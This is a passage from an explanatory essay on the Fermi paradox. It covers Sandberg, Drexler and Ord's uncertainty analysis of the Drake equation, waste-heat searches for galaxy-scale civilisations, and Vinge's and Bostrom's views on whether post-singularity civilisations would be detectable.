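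The model also fits the view that one expander is enough, because nearly all civilisations in it can stay quiet as long as a few don't. But it works only if loud civilisations are rare as well as quick to expand. By its estimates, a galaxy like ours will usually produce none, and each loud civilisation will end up with between a hundred thousand and thirty million galaxies.

### Whether there was anyone to see

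The simplest explanation of the silence is that nobody else is there. People often reject it because of the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. The equation multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form, the share of stars with planets, and the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Optimistic guesses for each factor give thousands of civilisations or more.

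In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued that estimating the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses hides how little anyone knows. In their simple example, nine factors each have a best guess of 0.1. The product is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21%, because a few very low factors can make the product tiny.

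The real factors are much less certain than that. Estimates of how easily life begins, for example, differ by many powers of ten. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allowed for this uncertainty and for the lack of any detected alien civilization. They put the chance that humanity is alone at 53% to 99.6% for the galaxy and 39% to 85% for the observable universe, depending on their assumptions.

This weakens any inference from silence to how civilisations behave. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced civilisations usually spread in a way astronomers would notice. If they are also 99% sure that many such civilisations exist within view, an empty sky should reduce that estimate to about 1%. If they think there is a 40% chance that nobody else is there, the estimate should fall only to 29%. If they are almost certain that humanity is alone, the estimate should hardly change, because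 the sky would look empty either way.

The waste-heat searches are therefore better evidence about the universe than about the singularity. They show that nearly complete conversion of galaxies is rare, but they can't distinguish a universe where civilisations choose restraint from one with no civilisations.

### Too strange to notice

Vinge suggested that we hear nothing from aliens because those past a singularity may be too weird for anyone to interact with. If so, people would be like Hutter's outsiders, mistaking evidence of intelligence for nature. Bostrom replied that a fast wave of colonisation should be noticeable however weird the colonists' thoughts were.

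Bostrom's position is stronger for civilisations that use large amounts of energy, because they must get rid of heat whatever they are thinking. Astronomers can check whether they have mistaken such a civilisation for a natural object. In ordinary galaxies, star formation produces infrared light and radio waves in a fairly constant ratio. Waste heat from machines would add infrared without the matching radio waves. When Michael Garrett applied this test in 2015 to the most suspicious galaxies from the WISE search, nearly all of them had about the radio brightness that star formation would produce.

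But Bostrom assumed that the colonists would change what they passed through. Superintelligences that spread widely and used little energy, or that kept to a few small objects such as Vinge's neutron stars, would escape detection in both the infrared and the radio tests. Their strangeness might explain why they chose to live that way, but a civilisation of ordinary minds that used as little energy would be just as hard to find.
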